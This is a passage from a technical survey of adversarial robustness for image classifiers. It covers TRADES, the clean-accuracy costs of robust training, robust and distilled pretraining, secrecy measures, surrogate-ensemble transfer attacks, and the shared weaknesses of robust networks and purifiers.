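where CE is the cross-entropy, x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far the probabilities q on the attacked image have moved from the probabilities p on the clean one. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 6 the total loss is about 1.46. Classic adversarial training would look only at the attacked image and compute −log 0.6, or 0.51. Raising β makes the network's answers more stable, usually at the expense of clean accuracy.

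Both methods are slow because every training step includes an attack. With the usual ten attack steps, robust fine-tuning takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. TRADES also needs more memory because existing implementations store the network's intermediate results for the clean and attacked images at the same time.

### The price in clean accuracy

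Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* provides this missing figure for all 186 networks in four RobustBench rankings. The fourth column of the table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, counting only networks with a published figure for exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

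| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Most robust network (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

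Under attack, the best ImageNet network still misclassifies about one in five of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, while an ordinary network misclassifies nearly all of them.

The losses are estimates. The published figures come from different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the main ranking learned from extra data, which hides part of the loss. Exact matches are also scarce in some cases, with only ten for CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* gives a larger average loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 when it includes approximate matches, but this average is doubtful because the entry for the most robust network implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure *VanillaBench* uses for that substitute architecture on CIFAR-10.

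A developer choosing a network may care more about how robust networks compare with the best ordinary network available than with the same architecture without adversarial training. The loss of accuracy on clean images is larger against the best ordinary network. The ten most robust networks trail it by an average of 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5% of clean images, and the most robust one at 8/255 misclassifies 6.4%, nearly thirteen times as many.

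Robust networks now lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network, trailing it by 4.3 points.

Robustness may also fail to carry over to other data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested adversarial training on five deepfake detectors and two datasets. Training against several attacks and surrogates made the detectors more robust to transfer attacks. But the benefit was limited across datasets, and adversarial training sometimes made a detector less robust when the attacker's conditions differed most from the defender's.

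### Starting from a robust checkpoint

Developers with little data can start from a network that someone else has trained to be robust. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained a network adversarially on a reduced version of ImageNet, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than the best previous result.

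In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted robust and ordinary ImageNet networks to new tasks by ordinary training and compared their accuracy on clean images. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new tasks. This is a reason to use a robust checkpoint even when attacks aren't a concern, but it doesn't show that the robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning.

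*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared more kinds of pretraining. Five of its 40 backbones had gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, and most of the others had gone through standard supervised training on labelled photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned every backbone with adversarial training or TRADES, under three limits on the fine-tuning. The accuracy in the table is an average over all datasets and tests.

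| Fine-tuning | Best average accuracy | Pretraining of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, 50 passes through the data | about 43% | Robust |
| All layers, 5 passes | about 41% | Robust |
| All layers, 50 passes | 66% | Ordinary, with labels |

Robust pretraining matters most when fine-tuning can't change the network much. Adding a new final layer can't remove the sensitivity of a frozen backbone, and five passes over the training data may not be enough to retrain the backbone. When fine-tuning updates all the layers for 50 passes, the network can learn robust features during that stage, and the best robustly pretrained entry ranked only ninth out of 80.

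That last comparison isn't entirely fair to robust pretraining. All five robust backbones trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, while the three winners trained on versions with 12,000 or 22,000 classes. The larger datasets may explain part of the winners' lead.

Going from medium to large networks improved the scores of ordinarily pretrained backbones by 43%, but those of robust backbones by only 12%, because the medium-sized robust backbones already scored well. No robust checkpoints existed for the smallest networks, which are the ones that fit on cheap devices.

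The study also reports that robust backbones did best when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining, as in the top entry on five of the six datasets. But all five backbones had been pretrained with classic adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which did better overall anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether changing the loss itself helped.

A classifier built on a public robust backbone still starts from weights that anyone can download, but its developers hope these weights are harder to exploit.

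### Starting from random weights

Training from random weights breaks the link with the public checkpoint, but small datasets then give poor accuracy. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Transfer Learning via Noisy Feature Distillation*, tried to keep the accuracy without inheriting the weights. Their network starts from random weights and learns the new task while imitating the public network's features on the task's own images. The training loss adds to the cross-entropy a penalty of

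λ · Σ (1/n_l) · ‖f_l(x, θ) − f_l(x, θ₀)‖²,

summed over several layers l. Here f_l is the output of layer l, n_l is the number of values in it, θ₀ holds the public network's weights and θ those of the new network. Learning from another network's features in this way is called feature distillation.

The researchers switched off a random 10% of the channels during training (dropout) to keep the imitation from becoming too exact. They also averaged the network's weights over the last part of training.

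The attack used Rezaei and Liu's method, which makes one feature of the public network very large, on photographs with a limit on how much each could be changed. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 over five classification tasks: dog breeds, bird species, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, final layer only | 77.2% | 92.1% |
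| Public weights, all layers fine-tuned | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Public weights, fine-tuned with feature distillation | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Random weights, feature distillation | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Random weights, feature distillation, dropout and averaging | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Random weights, task data only | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Compared with fine-tuning that used the same distillation penalty, the full method cut the average attack success rate on ResNet-50 from 66% to 4.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.9%. Most of that loss came from the dog-breed task, where accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 83.6%. ImageNet already contains these breeds, so the public weights were especially useful for that task. Training also took about four times as many steps.

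The third and fifth rows of the table give evidence about whether identical starting weights help an attacker. The two networks had the same architecture and task data and imitated the same public features, but the attack succeeded less than half as often on the one that started from random weights. They also differed in training length, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Chin and colleagues suggest that distillation makes two networks agree only on the training images, which are few, and leaves them free to differ elsewhere.

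The method doesn't need much task data. With a third of the training images, the ResNet-18 still had 72.7% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 9.3%. Training from random weights on the task data alone gave 39.2% clean accuracy.

The attacks used large perturbations. The original paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, but the later version, *Renofeation* (2020), gives it as 0.4 with the same results. The low success rate is impressive at either budget, but it applies only to attacks built on the public network. The researchers didn't test white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients, or attacks built on surrogates trained separately on the same task. Nothing in the method makes a network tolerate larger changes, so a white-box attack would probably succeed as it does on other ordinary networks. An attacker could also use the published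 method to train their own surrogates.

Chin and colleagues point out that their method relies on knowing that the attack comes from the public network, while adversarial training is meant for attacks in general. This helps explain why adversarial training did so much worse in the table. The adversarial training was also light, with only three PGD steps per image.

Wang, Yao and colleagues' 2018 defence, which moves a fine-tuned network's features away from the public ones, has the same limitation. *PubDef* also specifically targets transfer attacks from public networks, and is meant for developers who can accept only a minimal loss of clean accuracy.

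### Private data, unusual designs and secrecy

A developer can also make the target less similar to the surrogates an attacker is likely to use by training on private data, choosing an uncommon architecture or withholding the details of both. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) varied the data source, architecture and class balance, and found that attacks generally failed to transfer when the surrogate and the target had been trained under different conditions. No architecture stood out as the best surrogate.

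These differences help most against an attacker with one surrogate. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attacked seven image classifiers with growing collections of surrogates that differed from the targets in architecture and training settings. Adding surrogates raised the success rate in a regular pattern, and how quickly it rose depended on the target. In the deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues, at least one of many weak surrogates produced a successful attack in 64.48% of cases.

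Adding surrogates also takes less time and memory than it used to. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) presents an attack that uses only some of the surrogates at each step. With two of four surrogates per step, the attack took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4 and used 11.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 18.4. Its average success rate over eight targets was 44.4%, compared with 45.2% when it used all four.

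**Keeping training data private** prevents an attacker from training on the target's own images, but not from using similar ones. It can give little protection when the pretraining is public, as Bortsova and colleagues showed with eye images.

**An unusual architecture** gives more protection in some experiments. The four-surrogate attack succeeded on about 78% of images against two older CNNs, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but on only 30% and 34% against two transformers. The protection lasts until the attacker adds a surrogate of a similar design. A truly unusual architecture also has no public checkpoint, so the developer has to pay for pretraining or accept the lower accuracy of training from random weights. The ResNet-50s of Chin and colleagues averaged 68% accuracy when trained from random weights and 86% when pretrained.

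**Withholding details** has almost no downside. The checkpoint's name is probably the most useful detail to hide, because the backbone's weights helped the attacker so much in Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments. However, if the backbone is frozen, the classifier's scores can reveal which checkpoint it came from. An attacker can also test guesses by submitting images. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that combines 20 surrogates and uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight each one gets. Its targeted attacks succeeded on a variety of networks with an average of three queries, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods needed. A query limit would have to be extremely strict to stop it.

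These measures can still be worth taking because they make attacks harder and protect against careless ones. But they don't make the network itself more robust, so their value depends on what the attacker has and can find out.

### When robust networks resemble one another

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarial training has a drawback, because the robust networks it produces make better surrogates than ordinary ones. They obtained an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 CNN and vision transformer architectures. To save time, they used "free" adversarial training, which trains on each batch of images several times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.

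The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, in both versions. The attack on 2,000 ImageNet photographs used MIG, a method that averages the gradient over a series of darker copies of the image and builds up momentum from step to step. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
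|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained (robust) targets kept most of their accuracy against attacks built on ordinary surrogates, but did worse than undefended networks against attacks built on robust surrogates. This held for attacks between CNNs and transformers as well as within each family, though robust targets did worst against robust surrogates of their own family.

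To explain this, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels influenced the networks' classifications. In a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If robust networks all learn to use large, recognisable parts like these, an attack on them should work on many of the networks. This fits the earlier suggestion that robust networks are good surrogates because they respond to more general patterns, but a few example pictures aren't enough to establish it.

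The size of the attack limits what we can learn from the table about well-defended networks. The researchers trained their robust networks against changes of up to 2/255 but attacked them with changes of up to 16/255. A white-box PGD attack at 5/255 already reduced the eight robust targets to 6% to 13% accuracy. At 16/255 the defence could offer little protection, so the result mainly shows how well the surrogates' attacks transfer when the changes are much larger than those used in training.

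For this reason, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a smaller budget in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They took four robust classifiers from RobustBench, made PGD examples on each and tested them on the other three. They counted only images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attack. The table gives attack success rates, with transfer averaged over the three surrogates.

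| Robust target | White-box, 4/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 18.7% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% | 95.2% | 47.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% | 92.4% | 44.7% |

PGD attacks made on one robust network fooled another 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and 37.2% of the time at 16/255. The robust networks share weaknesses, but attacks rarely transfer between them at the usual budget. At 4/255, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time, and the strongest specialised transfer attack fooled them 14.3% of the time. Between robust networks, that specialised attack succeeded only 5.9% of the time, about as often as PGD, so robust networks were harder to fool when the attacker could choose the method.

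The larger budget also changes the results for ordinary networks. At 16/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time, while those made on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. This confirms that robust surrogates can be dangerous to undefended networks, but Wang and colleagues caution that such large changes may spoil the image for any network.

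They also mapped each network's sensitivity to pixels, marking every pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive according to its input gradient. The maps of robust networks resembled one another, but those of ordinary networks had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust networks' maps. Sharing an architecture made little difference by itself. At 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

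A transfer attack can't do more damage than the best white-box attack with the same budget, however good the surrogate is. A network's white-box robustness therefore also limits the damage from attacks made using a shared robust checkpoint. Neither study tested several classifiers fine-tuned from one such checkpoint, where transfer attacks would probably come closer to this limit.

Shared weaknesses were much more serious in purification, another kind of defence, which cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it. Ordinary PGD at 4/255, computed without the purifier, fooled the protected classifier between 5.0% and 32.8% of the time. They then ran PGD through a simple diffusion purifier as the surrogate, averaging over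 its random noise. The resulting images, which took 2.3 minutes each to make, succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time, or 80.4% on average with the unprotected classifier included.

The attacker in this experiment knew the classifier exactly and lacked only the purifier, so the success rates would be lower for someone who had to guess both. The attacker's choice of surrogate purifier clearly mattered. Images made through the diffusion surrogate fooled the diffusion purifier DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for images made through a simple blurring filter.

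Some systems switch between defences at random, so that an attacker can't know which one will process an image. Wang and colleagues argue that this offers little protection if one image can fool all the defences, although they didn't test a system that switches. They recommend training the defences to be sensitive to different pixels, which would make each one less useful as a surrogate for attacking the others. This is also a proposal, and it is unknown how much it would reduce accuracy.
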